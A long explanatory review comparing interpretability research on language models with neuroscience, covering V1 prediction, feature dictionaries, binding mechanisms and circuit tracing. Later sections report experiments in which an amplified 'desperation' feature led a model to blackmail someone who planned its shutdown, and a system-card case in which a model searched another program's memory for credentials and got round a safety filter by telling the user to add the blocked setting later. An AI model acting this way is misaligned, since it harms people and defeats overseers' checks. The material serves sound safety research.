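The first number is the share of V1 cells that neuroscientists had studied properly. Experimenters tended to look for cells that responded strongly. Olshausen estimated that they missed 5–10% of cells because the electrical signals were small, another 5–10% because the cells didn't respond to the images, and 50–60% because the cells rarely fired. Allowing for some overlap, that left 40%, which Olshausen called generous. The second number is the share of the variance in those cells' responses to natural scenes that the standard models could predict, which was 30–40%.

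0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16

Neuroscientists could account for roughly 15% of what V1 was doing. Olshausen also questioned the division of its cells into simple and complex, which may partly reflect the images experimenters chose to show. They had to choose because even a patch of 8 by 8 pixels with 64 shades of grey has 2³⁸⁴ possible versions, more than 10¹⁰⁰, and they mostly chose bars, spots and gratings.

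Both of Olshausen's numbers measure how well researchers can predict a cell's firing from the image, not what the firing does to other cells. The 85% is therefore a gap in the catalogue, and filling it wouldn't by itself explain how V1 computes anything. The gap also weakens the sceptical argument a little, because neuroscientists' experience with an incomplete catalogue of V1 doesn't show how far a complete one would have taken them.

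Later recordings confirmed that the early samples of neurons had made the visual cortex look better understood than it was. In *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) recorded from all the layers of V1 at once in anaesthetised cats that were shown natural movies. They kept all 103 cells that fired more than once a second on average and tried to predict when each would fire. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions for most cells scored close to 0.5, even with a flexible model that beat the standard linear one on 94 of the cells. No model based on the image alone could have predicted all the firing, because the cortex's responsiveness changed over a few minutes. Technology Networks' *Nine Out of Ten Visual Neurons Don't Work the Way We Thought* reports that an Allen Institute survey in mice found that cells fitting the classical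 descriptions make up a very small fraction of the visual cortex.

Models now predict neurons' responses much better than they did then. In *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025) recorded 29,608 V1 neurons in six mice viewing tens of thousands of natural images. An artificial neural network predicted 73% of the explainable variance, which is the part of the variation in a neuron's response that depends on the image rather than on noise, compared with 31% for an older type of model. For a smaller set of monkey neurons, the new models predicted 56%.

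These averages leave out about half of the mouse neurons, which didn't respond reliably to repeats of the same image. Repeating Olshausen's multiplication with the 14,504 that remained gives 0.49 × 0.73, or about 36%. The comparison is rough because it uses still images and counts only explainable variance. But it suggests that the catalogue has more than doubled in twenty years and is still far from complete.

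Better prediction can also lead to ideas about mechanism. Du and colleagues shrank their network to a small separate model for each neuron and lost almost no accuracy. They then looked at why some neurons respond alike to different pictures of the same texture. In the models, this tolerance arose mostly at the last step, which combines signals from across an area of the image, instead of building up gradually from stage to stage. Neuroscientists can test this explanation, though the mouse's own circuit may produce the same tolerance in another way. *From Prediction to Understanding* uses Ptolemy's astronomy to show that a model can predict without describing the real mechanism. Ptolemy's model predicted the positions of the planets using circles on circles that don't exist.

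More data can only help so much here, too. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) tentatively concludes that two to three hours of recording should be enough to model a single visual neuron in a mouse or macaque well, provided researchers learn the shared parts of the model from many animals. In its simulations, however, when the shared part was wrong, the model's accuracy levelled off below perfect, however much data it received.

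### What a unit responds to and what it is for

A neuron's tuning can be a misleading guide to its function. *Network model of shape-from-shading* (Lehky and Sejnowski, 1988) describes a small artificial network trained to work out how a surface curves from the shading in a picture of it. Many of the units between the input and the output responded best to bars or edges at particular angles, much like cells in V1. Anyone who had recorded from these units without knowing the task would have called them bar or edge detectors, but the network used them to compute curvature.

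The subtitle of their paper states the conclusion, that "neural function arises from both receptive and projective fields". A unit's receptive field is the pattern of input that activates it. Its projective field is the pattern of effects it has on the units that come after it. For a simple artificial neuron, both can be written in one line:

contribution to the next stage = ReLU(v · x) u

Here x is the input, v is the list of incoming weights and u is the list of outgoing weights. A unit's tuning depends only on v, so two units with the same v but different u will respond identically to every picture but affect the units they feed into differently.

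For example, a bright vertical stripe in a photograph could be a painted line or the sunlit ridge of a column. A unit that responds to such stripes is active in both cases. It serves as evidence of a ridge if its outgoing weights raise the network's estimate of how sharply the surface bends, and as evidence of a line if they lead to units that detect road markings. An experimenter could not tell which role it plays just by recording its responses to stripes.

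Tuning can still be good evidence about an algorithm if researchers know what to compare it with. Whittington and Dorrell (2026), in *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, argue that a few simple facts about brains greatly restrict the algorithms a brain can learn, such as that neurons can't fire at negative rates and have limited energy and space. Without such constraints, a network could often mix its variables across its neurons in many equivalent ways, and the tuning of any one neuron would be weak evidence about the algorithm. Whittington and Dorrell find that models trained on a task under these constraints can predict the tuning of single neurons, and that this tuning is characteristic of the algorithm.

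The clock and pizza methods of addition are a similar case. Researchers could learn from whether the activations formed a ring or a filled disc because they already had two formulas that predicted different shapes. A dictionary of a language model's features seldom comes with such a list of candidate algorithms.

### Two features for "green"

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary results, describes the same problem in a language model. The researchers asked Claude to name the colour of grass in one word. Two of the active cross-layer transcoder features looked almost the same. Both were active on the word "green" and in code about the colour, directly promoted tokens related to green, and sat in similar middle layers. The model still answered "Green" when the researchers suppressed the first feature, but it answered "Red" when they suppressed the second.

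To find how the two green features differed, the researchers looked at which later features each one connects to. They used a measure called TWERA, which starts from the direct connections implied by the weights and adjusts them for how the features are active together in real text. The adjustment should reduce the influence of accidental links between features that rarely occur together. The first green feature fed features for hex codes, the six-character codes that specify colours on web pages. The second fed features for naming colours in several languages, including one that makes the model output "green".

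If the first feature represents green as a hex code, suppressing it should matter when the question is about hex codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing the feature changed the answer from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). The feature had seemed to do nothing because the first prompt didn't require it.

A question about the colour of a sapphire gave a similar result with three features. One was for naming the colour blue, one seemed to stand for red, green and blue as a group, and one for colour in general. Of the three, only the first changed the answer when suppressed.

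The researchers then collected ten groups of three to five lookalike features, in each of which only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when suppressed. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group from most to least likely to be the effective one. They repeated the ranking with the features in different orders, so that the right answer appeared in every position twice. The score is

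normalised rank = (position given to the effective feature − 1) / (number of features − 1)

A score of 0 means that Opus always put the effective feature first, and guessing would give 0.5 on average.

| Information about each feature | Mean normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts, plus the tokens it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts, plus the later features it connects to | 0.381 |
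| All three | 0.355 |

In a group of four, guessing would put the effective feature in position 2.5 on average. A score of 0.457 corresponds to position 2.4, and a score of 0.355 to about 2.1. With the activating texts, Opus was therefore only slightly better than guessing at picking out the effective feature. The connections helped more than the promoted tokens did, but Opus was still wrong much of the time.

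The researchers chose these groups because the features looked alike, so the scores don't mean that labels are nearly useless in general. Ten groups is also a small sample, and the scores depend on how well Opus used the information. But lookalike features are a practical problem because, according to Anthropic, people who audit a model often have to find the one feature, among many similar ones, that contributes to a worrying behaviour.

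The researchers tried the method on several features related to desperation. In their test, an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail them. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. Only one of the desperation features had connections that suggested acting on desperation, while the others connected to features for discussing it. Amplifying that one feature led the model to resort to blackmail, but amplifying the others did not.

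A monitor that treated all the desperation features alike could therefore raise an alarm whenever a character in a story was desperate. The experiment shows that features with nearly the same description can differ in a way that matters for safety. It doesn't show that the model would ever, without intervention, activate the effective feature strongly enough to blackmail anyone.

### Recording and changing everything

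AI researchers often respond to the comparison with neuroscience by pointing out that their experiments are much easier. Olah makes this case in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). An AI researcher can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs without noise, whereas a neuroscientist can record from a limited number of cells, and only until the probe has to come out or the animal dies. A network's weights also show how strong each connection is and whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, which even a complete map of a brain's connections wouldn't show. Olah describes recognising individual neurons in pictures that a colleague studying the same network had posted on Twitter.

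Some of Olah's advantages apply mainly to image models. The early layers of InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 distinct neurons, compared with about 150 million in human V1, because the model applies copies of each neuron to different parts of the picture. A person can study 1,000 neurons one by one, but not the millions of features in a language model's dictionary. Olah also recommends generating an image from random noise by repeatedly adjusting its pixels to excite a chosen neuron. Whatever appears in the image is there because it excites the neuron, which helps separate what the neuron detects from what tends to occur alongside it. This is harder with text, because researchers can't gradually turn one word into another.

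Still, the access is extraordinary, and it encouraged Anthropic to write in 2023 that the next main obstacle to interpreting large language models seemed to be "engineering rather than science".

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the standard methods of neuroscience could explain a chip when they could record every transistor and disable any of them. They studied the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and early Atari consoles. Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections between its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulated copy to run Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Jonas and Kording checked whether their results led to the explanation that engineering students learn, in which the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers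 held in small stores called registers, and saves the result.

Jonas and Kording began by disabling the chip's transistors one at a time. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. A few hundred more mattered for only one or two of the games. Jonas and Kording knew that these transistors do simple jobs, such as part of an addition, but a neuroscientist might conclude from the same results that the chip has Donkey Kong transistors. Bushnaq's warning about looking for a "Safari-related transistor" applies to this mistake.

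Jonas and Kording then measured the transistors' tuning and found that some switched on at rates that depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed. The tuning curves looked much like those of visual neurons. They plotted five of these transistors, and knew that none was directly involved in setting the brightness.

Their last method is the closest to a feature dictionary. It describes the activity of all the transistors as a combination of six underlying signals. One matched the chip's clock, which keeps its operations in step, and another matched the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. The chip really uses both, so the labels were right, but Jonas and Kording thought they gave little insight into how the chip processes information.

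The study is good evidence that complete data and correct labels don't by themselves explain how a system works, but weaker evidence about how hard it is to get from them to an explanation of a language model. Donkey Kong is stored in the game's code, not in the chip, so nobody should expect to find it in particular transistors. A language model's abilities are in its weights, so it makes more sense to look there for parts that serve a particular behaviour. Jonas and Kording also observed the chip only while it started up three games. They acknowledge that they would have learned more from disabling transistors if they had made the chip repeat a single operation. AI researchers can come closer to isolating an operation by choosing prompts that differ in one respect.

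The study also doesn't rule out better methods. The activating texts hardly helped with the green features, but Anthropic's researchers had the weights and could calculate where each feature's signal went. Neuroscientists usually can't do this, so access to the weights made a difference once the researchers used it to study outputs.

### Interventions that separate explanations

Even when researchers can switch off any component, the result may be hard to interpret. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain region involved in song immediately impairs the bird's singing, but if researchers destroy the region permanently, the singing gets worse and then recovers. The sudden change disturbs other circuits that can function without the region. A related complication in language models is that after researchers ablate an attention head, later parts of the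 model can partly compensate, by an amount that varies from one input to the next.

Neuroscientists have explained some circuits by designing interventions to distinguish between possible explanations. In one experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity in matching areas on the two sides of the brain predicted the movement. Each side might have been keeping the plan by itself, both might have been storing copies, or each might have needed the other. After the researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon returned to the right pattern, but after they silenced both, the pattern didn't recover before the wait ended. So either side could hold the plan, and an intact side could restore the other.

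Tuning couldn't have shown which explanation was right, because neurons on both sides would predict the movement under all three. The experiment also narrows the sceptical argument. Neuroscientists do have accounts of how some circuits work, but they got them by testing specific hypotheses, not by extending the catalogue.

### Wiring before function

The worm *C. elegans* is the reverse case. It has only about 300 neurons, and researchers published a nearly complete map of their connections in 1986, long before they could record from many of the neurons at once. Jonas and Kording write that no method for getting from anatomy to function goes much further than sorting cells into types, which suggests that the map isn't enough to work out what the worm's circuits do.

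The map of the worm's wiring leaves out a lot, including the strength of the connections and how each cell turns its inputs into an output. In 2023, Francesco Randi and colleagues activated the worm's neurons one at a time and watched how the others responded. The signals didn't spread as the wiring predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that reach cells they have no direct connection to. In an artificial neural network, every effect of one activation on another passes through operations that researchers can inspect, so reading its weights is easier than the worm example suggests. But a large language model is also much bigger, with billions of weights compared to the worm's thousands of connections.

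Researchers have got further with the fruit fly by combining its wiring with knowledge of what a circuit is for. In 2024, Janne Lappalainen and colleagues built a model of the cells that process motion in the fly's visual system, using the measured connections among 64 types of cell. They didn't know the properties of the individual cells and connections, so they set those values by training the model to detect motion. The activity of the model's cells agreed with recordings from 26 earlier studies, although its training used no recordings.

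This is an impressive use of a wiring diagram, but it doesn't solve AI researchers' problem. They can read a network's activity directly, so they don't need to predict it, and they already know the strength of every connection. The fly researchers' main advantage was knowing what the circuit computes. To use the same approach on a language model, researchers first have to find out which features and weights belong to a circuit and what it computes.

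### Who knows more about what they study

In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the stronger claim that neuroscientists know more about the brains of AI researchers than AI researchers know about their AIs, even though neuroscientists can't record every neuron. They accept that this is partly because neuroscience is much older and better funded. They guess that in early 2025 interpretability had about 0.1% as many people and 0.01% as much money as work on making AI more capable. But they also take the comparison as a sign that interpretability is hard.

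The claim is plausible if it means the total amount of knowledge. Neuroscientists know a great deal about cells, chemicals and diseases, and Anthropic notes that their work has led to targeted treatments for conditions such as epilepsy. The claim is much less convincing if it means knowledge of how circuits compute. Jonas and Kording say that neuroscientists don't generally know how the output of a brain area depends on its input. Lindsey and colleagues have at least partly traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, but nobody has traced, neuron by neuron, how a person does it.

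Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that exact knowledge of a network's arithmetic shouldn't count for much because it is at the wrong level. They compare it to using quantum fields to explain a car's differential, the gears that let two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. That is a fair point about weights, but by the same standard, much of what neuroscientists know about synaptic chemistry wouldn't count as understanding how a person thinks.

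## Learning a language's words without its grammar

In 2024, Anthropic compared a model's features to words and its internal states to sentences. Because a sentence is more than its words, the comparison can be extended to grammar, which corresponds to the rules for combining features. A list of active features is then like a sentence with its words shuffled. A researcher who has only the list may know what the sentence is about but not what it means.

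On this view, interpretability researchers have much of the vocabulary but still need the grammar. How much they are missing depends on how much a person can understand from words alone, which linguists have measured, and on whether neural networks have anything that works like a grammar.

### How much people understand without grammar

Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022), in *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, took sentences from real English and Russian texts and reduced each to its verb, subject and object, as in "chewed", "bone" and "dog". They removed any word endings that would reveal the nouns' roles and put the two nouns in random order. Participants had to pick the noun doing the action, so guessing would be right half the time.

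In four experiments, English speakers averaged between 88% and 90% accuracy. Russian speakers averaged 87%, even though Russian marks who does what mainly with word endings, not word order. The researchers also trained small neural networks on the same task in 30 languages. The networks' median accuracy was also 87%, although their input included the endings in languages that have them.

People can do this because most of what people write is plausible. Participants did best when the subject was a living thing and the object wasn't, as in "guys cooked food", and worst when it was the other way around, as in "shops have owners". They also had trouble when both nouns were living things, because "Petrarch meets Laura" makes as much sense in reverse.

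Mahowald and colleagues conclude that grammar is needed to identify the doer in at most 10–15% of such sentences. The share could be higher, because people often guess right. Someone who knew the answer for 78% of the sentences and guessed the rest would also score 89%. But the study left out sentences with pronouns, which often show their role by their form ("she" or "her"). The researchers estimate that, with those included, English word order is redundant about 95% of the time. This estimate covers only picking out the subject and object of one verb, and a long sentence has many more relations to work out.

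A researcher who reads only lists of features should expect a similar record, mostly right about ordinary text and often wrong about unusual text. Tests on ordinary text would then make the method look better than it is. Mahowald and colleagues describe this problem in research on language models. Some models trained on text with scrambled word order score only a few percentage points lower on standard tests. If the words are enough most of the time, a model can fail on every sentence that depends on grammar and still get a good average score.

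### What the words leave open

"The user deceived the assistant" and "the assistant deceived the user" contain the same words, and both are plausible, so a list of the words doesn't show who deceived whom. A list also doesn't show what a negation applies to. Suppose it contains "assistant", "delete", "file", "tell", "user" and "not". The assistant may have deleted a file and not told the user, or it may have told the user that it did not delete the file.

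The problem grows quickly when several people have several attributes. Suppose a text describes two people, each with a different job and a different country. There are two ways to match the jobs to the people and two ways to match the countries, so the same six words fit four different texts. With n people, the number is

n! × n!

For five people, there are 120 × 120, or 14,400, possible arrangements. Finding the right one would take up to 14 yes-or-no questions, even though the list has only 15 words. Plausibility is little help, because almost anyone could be a nurse or live in Peru.

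An SAE gives a separate feature list for each token, so the lists are usually less jumbled than this. The feature for nurses will be active at the word "nurse", and a researcher can look at the text to see whose job it is. But attention moves information between tokens, so the features for several people and jobs may be active together at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The text also shows only how the words should go together. The model might have combined them differently, and a researcher would want to know that when the model makes a mistake.

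### How language models keep track of who has what

Researchers call the network's solution to this problem binding. Feng and Steinhardt studied it in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), using texts in which, for example, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. The model then has to name the city where Bob lives. It can't have learned in training which country goes with Bob, so it must store that pairing in its activations.

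They found that the model adds a kind of tag, which they call a binding ID, to each name and each country:

activation at "Alice" = vector for Alice + name tag 1

activation at "France" = vector for France + attribute tag 1

activation at "Bob" = vector for Bob + name tag 2

activation at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + attribute tag 2

To answer a question about Bob, the model looks for the attribute whose tag matches Bob's.

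Feng and Steinhardt tested this by swapping the tags. They averaged the difference between tag 2 and tag 1 over hundreds of texts, so that the names and countries cancelled out. They then added this difference to the activation at the first country and subtracted it from the activation at the second. If the tags do the pairing, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. In a LLaMA model with 30 billion parameters, the share of answers that matched the original text fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. Swapping the name tags instead had the same effect, and swapping both kinds restored at least 97% of the answers. Random vectors of the same length made almost no difference.

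The tags also worked across tasks. On the capitals task with three people, where guessing gives 33% accuracy, the task's own tags gave 88%, tags from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and tags from a task with short biographies gave only 47%. The swaps generally worked better in larger models. Feng and Steinhardt also found a question-answering task for which the model used a different mechanism.

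These tags are a counterpart to grammar because they work the same way whatever the name or country is, much as an English subject normally comes before its verb whatever the subject is. It is less clear how they would appear in a feature dictionary. *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024) found that the part of the activations involved in binding mainly encodes the order in which entities and attributes appear. An SAE might therefore represent a tag as a feature labelled something like "second item mentioned". That label would be accurate, but it wouldn't indicate that the model uses the feature to connect Bob with Thailand.

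### Reading statements instead of words

Once researchers can find the tags, they can try to read whole statements from a model's activations. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) did this with a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*. They trained four simple classifiers, called probes, to read names, countries, jobs and foods from the activations, with one probe for each category. At each token, a probe returns either a value, such as "Peru", or nothing. A program then compares the tag on each country, job and food with the tags on the names and chooses the best match. If the tag on "Peru" best matches the tag on "Greg", the result is LivesIn(Greg, Peru).

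To compare tags, the researchers had to find the directions in which the model stores them. They took a text that paired two people with two countries, then moved the names' tags to their midpoint and the countries' tags to theirs, so that the model could only guess which country went with which person. They then measured which small changes to a name and a country, made together, would raise the probability of the right answer. Fifty of the 5,120 dimensions were enough to capture the tags.

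Each test text contained six statements about two people. The table shows how often each method got all six right.

| Text | Propositional probes | Same probes, tags compared in random directions | Asking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 97% | 0% | 100% |
| Short stories | 55% | 0% | 93% |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 26% | 0% | 40% |

The middle column is almost a direct test of knowing the words without the grammar. On the template sentences, each of the four probes found exactly the right set of words at least 99% of the time. But without a meaningful way to compare tags, the program never got all six statements right. Its overlap with the true statements was the level expected from matching half the attributes to the right person.

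The scores on stories and Spanish are low partly because the measure counts one mistake as a complete failure, and partly because the word probes make errors. The food probe found exactly the right foods in only 58% of the Spanish texts.

The probes were most useful when the model's answers were wrong. When the researchers put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before the template sentences, asking the model gave a fully correct set of statements only 7% of the time, while the probes gave one 98% of the time. The model evidently still represented who had which job and country, even though its answers did not reflect this. In tests of gender bias, the probes were less biased than the model's answers but still biased, which suggests that stereotypes had also affected the binding itself.

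This method recovers only a small part of what grammar conveys. The program treats any country in the text as a place where someone lives, so it could easily turn "Greg has never been to Peru" into LivesIn(Greg, Peru). In texts about three people, it also had trouble telling the second from the third. Feng and colleagues leave to later work both changes over time and relations in which each participant has a role.

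### Several ways to find the same answer

A single system of tags would be a very simple grammar. Later work has found more than one mechanism. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, separated three of them by giving a model two texts that would lead each mechanism to a different answer:

| | Pairs, in order | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | What does Tim love? |
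| Second text | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | What does Ann love? |

The researchers ran the model on the original text but replaced its activations at the last token with those from the second text. If those activations identify the pair by its position as the second one, the model should output "jam". If they identify the pair by Ann's name, it should output "ale", Ann's drink in the original. If they point directly to the word "pie", it should output "pie".

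The models used all three mechanisms. With twenty groups of items in the text, position mostly determined the answer when the question was about the beginning or end of the list. In the middle, position accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour, and the other two mechanisms had more influence. A formula combining all three matched the models' predictions 95% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found much the same mixture in nine models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. This supports the hope that networks have a compact grammar, although the evidence covers only simple lists and the retrieval of one item.

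Attributes also change, as when someone moves a watch from one box to another. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models* (Oh and Demberg, 2026) reports a small set of attention heads that pass along the updated binding and use it when the model answers a question. In Gemma models, the binding information appears in both the queries and the keys that attention compares, but in Llama models it is mainly in the keys. So two models that solve the same problem can need somewhat different descriptions.

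A researcher may not be able to read all the updated facts in one place, either. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that probes couldn't consistently recover the contents of all the boxes from a single token's activations, even in Llama 3.1 70B. The model may instead compute a box's contents only when they are needed.

### Features that already contain a relation

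In the examples so far, the words ("Greg" and "nurse") have been separate from the grammar (the tags), but some directions in a model's activations seem to combine the two. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each implying a trait such as patience or bravery. While the model read about one character, its activations contained both that character's trait and the previous character's. The direction for "the current character is patient" was almost unrelated to the one for "the previous character is patient".

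The model uses the information about the previous character for some purposes but not others. Bogdan and Lindsey could affect the model's answers about who came after Alice, or whether two neighbouring characters had opposite traits, by changing this information. But changing it had virtually no effect on whether the model said anyone in the list was tall. A probe could read the answer from those activations, but the model got it from the tokens that described the tall character.

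This may explain why many models can't reliably identify what Bob prepares when given "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks". A model has to link "food" to both people and both verbs. Qwen3-32B scored barely above chance, and much larger open models often failed too. Most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro did best. Nobody has shown how they do it, so the binding rules that researchers found in older models may be incomplete for newer ones.

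Features for the previous character would also be easy to mislabel from the texts that activate them. A feature for "the previous character is patient" would be active in descriptions of other characters, who might not be patient.

### The present speaker and the other speaker

Emotions give a clearer example of a relation inside a feature. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had a model write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant, each with a randomly chosen emotion. They then extracted a direction for each of 171 emotions from Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations during each speaker's turns.

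The directions depended on whether the emotion belonged to the current speaker. The direction for the assistant's fear during its own turn was nearly the same as the direction for the person's fear during theirs. But the directions for the current speaker's fear and the other speaker's fear were almost perpendicular.

This distinction is like the one between "I" and "you", which refer to different people depending on who is talking. The directions don't belong to the assistant in particular, and Sofroniew and colleagues found the same pattern when they replaced the two speakers with "Person 1" and "Person 2". The present-speaker directions also resembled those extracted from third-person stories. People sometimes describe the distinction too loosely, as one between the model's own emotions and those of others, as the blog Astral Codex Ten does.

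The study also gives some idea of how the model handles negation. When a user wrote about not feeling a certain emotion, early layers represented the emotion almost as strongly as when the user did feel it. By the later layers, the strength of that representation had fallen to nearly zero. A reader would therefore need a grammar to interpret a list of features from an early layer, while a list from a later layer would already reflect the negation.

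In other texts, two characters felt different emotions. When the text mentioned one of them again, that character's emotion became active in the later layers and the other's stayed low. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a direction that always represented a character's emotion, even when it wasn't relevant, and didn't find a convincing one. They think the model may instead retrieve the emotion through attention when needed.

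### The same feature in a plan and in a refusal

Safety researchers want to know whether a model that represents an action as dangerous is about to take it or refuse. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a case in which a user asked an early version to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature. The model didn't have the necessary credentials. When the user replied, "But you did it before!", it searched the computer for credentials and eventually tried to extract them from another program's memory. A feature labelled "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points and peaked when the model suggested reading that memory.

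Astral Codex Ten reported that blocking features like this one made the model even more aggressive, because it used them in thoughts such as "This is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it." According to the card, however, suppressing the feature made the model less likely to hunt for credentials. The model didn't consider searching the other program and instead tried to do the task by ordinary means. Amplifying the feature also reduced the hunting, but this time because the model stopped, pointed out that the task was unsafe and often refused to continue.

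In some other cases, moderate amplification made the bad action more likely, but stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic thinks such features represent both the dangerous action and a negative attitude towards it. Weak activation may make the action more salient, while strong activation may trigger a refusal through the negative attitude. As evidence, the card notes that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative, though even the closest were only slightly similar.

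This supports the point that a label such as "risky" doesn't show whether the model is planning something or deciding against it. But it is only partly a case of missing grammar, because in Anthropic's explanation the outcome depends on how strong the feature is, and written words don't vary in strength.

Interpreting another case in the card depends more on how the features fit together. A safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous setting into a script. The model agreed with the filter, then wrote a version without the setting but with a comment telling the user to add it later. Features for evasion, secrecy and breaking rules were active as it did so, which could have meant that the model was knowingly doing something wrong. But a tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features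 reflected the act of getting round a check, not a belief that this was wrong. The tool's output can include made-up details, so this conclusion isn't certain either.

The same problem comes up when Anthropic uses features to monitor training. It flags transcripts in which features for deception, unsafe behaviour and similar concepts are unusually active, then has to discard many groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction about a character who fits it. The features narrow the search, but someone or something still has to read the transcripts. With Claude Haiku 4.5's desperation features, researchers needed the connections to tell whether the model was discussing desperation or acting on it.

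### Where networks are unlike languages

English speakers use much the same rules of word order with nearly every verb, so a learner who masters one rule can understand many new sentences. Children have to be able to learn these rules, which probably helps to keep them manageable. A network's rules don't have to be learnable by anyone else. The binding tags and the mixture of three retrieval mechanisms suggest that networks do have some general rules, but binding is a task that favours them, because a model has to be able to connect any name with any attribute. Other computations may rely on thousands of narrow rules, as in the bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic, in which case the analogy makes the remaining work look easier than it is.

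A grammar also does less than a program, because it lets a reader work out what a sentence means but not what the speaker will say next. When Feng and colleagues told the model to give the opposite answer, their probes decoded its statements about Greg and Laura almost perfectly, but those statements alone didn't show that it was about to answer wrongly. The letters-and-words comparison has no counterpart for the weights, and adding grammar supplies only part of one.

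The analogy also makes the vocabulary seem more reliable than it is. A French dictionary records how French speakers use their words, and a learner who doubts an entry can ask one of them. Researchers label a model's features from the outside, like travellers who compile a word list by noting when the locals make each sound. Some entries will be wrong in ways that become clear only when the travellers try to follow a conversation.

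The analogy does understate how much grammar a dictionary can contain. Directions such as "the other speaker is afraid" already include some, so researchers could learn part of it by labelling features more carefully. But this approach has a limit. A model that represented 1,000 names and 1,000 jobs would need a million features to have one for every combination, such as "Greg is a nurse". With separate features for names and jobs, it would need only 2,000, plus a few tags to connect them. This saving is a strong reason to expect networks to keep many of their words separate and combine them as needed, and a longer dictionary won't show how they combine them.

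## How much computation has been traced since features were found

In March 2025, ten months after releasing its dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, Anthropic published circuit tracing, the method that produces attribution graphs. Its researchers reported how often the method worked, how long it took and how much it missed, so their results measure the remaining work more directly than any analogy.

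### How circuit tracing works

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, replaced a model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can add to the output of that layer's MLP and all later ones. For the third layer, the transcoder's estimate of the MLP's output is

ŷ₃ = D₁₃ a₁ + D₂₃ a₂ + D₃₃ a₃

Here a₁ is the list of feature strengths at layer 1, and D₁₃ is the grid of numbers that sets what those features add at layer 3. Training improves the accuracy of the estimates at every layer and penalises active features, much as SAE training does. The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. The largest transcoder had 10 million features for the small model and 30 million for Haiku.

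The researchers then choose a prompt and make two adjustments specific to it. First, they add back any difference between the transcoder's estimate and the real MLP output, so that the final answer exactly matches the model's. These corrections appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but are themselves unexplained. Second, they hold attention fixed by recording how much each position in the text drew from each earlier one and treating those amounts as constants.

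With attention fixed, each feature's input is a simple sum, in which an earlier feature s contributes to a later feature t

(strength of s) × (weight from s to t)

If a feature for Dallas has a strength of 4 and its weight to a feature for Texas is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the Texas feature. The Texas feature becomes active if the contributions from all earlier features, tokens and error nodes add up to more than its threshold. Each arrow in the graph is one of these contributions.

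Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so the researchers have to prune. They put the sizes of the direct contributions in a grid A, scaled so that each node's inputs add up to 1, and calculate

A + A² + A³ + …

The matrix A holds the direct influences, A² those that pass through one other node, and so on. The sum gives each node's total influence on the answer, and the researchers keep the most influential nodes. This typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows.

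People then group similar features by hand. When the 18-layer model completed an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features were active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts. Only the initial D mattered for the acronym, so the researchers treated the three as one. They tried to automate the grouping, but no method was good enough.

The graph is only a hypothesis, because it describes the transcoder's version of the computation. To test it, the researchers suppress or amplify groups of features in the original model and check whether other features and the answer change as the graph predicts.

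### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, and how it completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It might have recalled this in one step, having seen similar sentences in training, or it might have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas.

The graph contains both routes. In the longer one, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate others that promote naming a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to activate features for saying "Austin". The shorter route runs more directly from Dallas to the answer.

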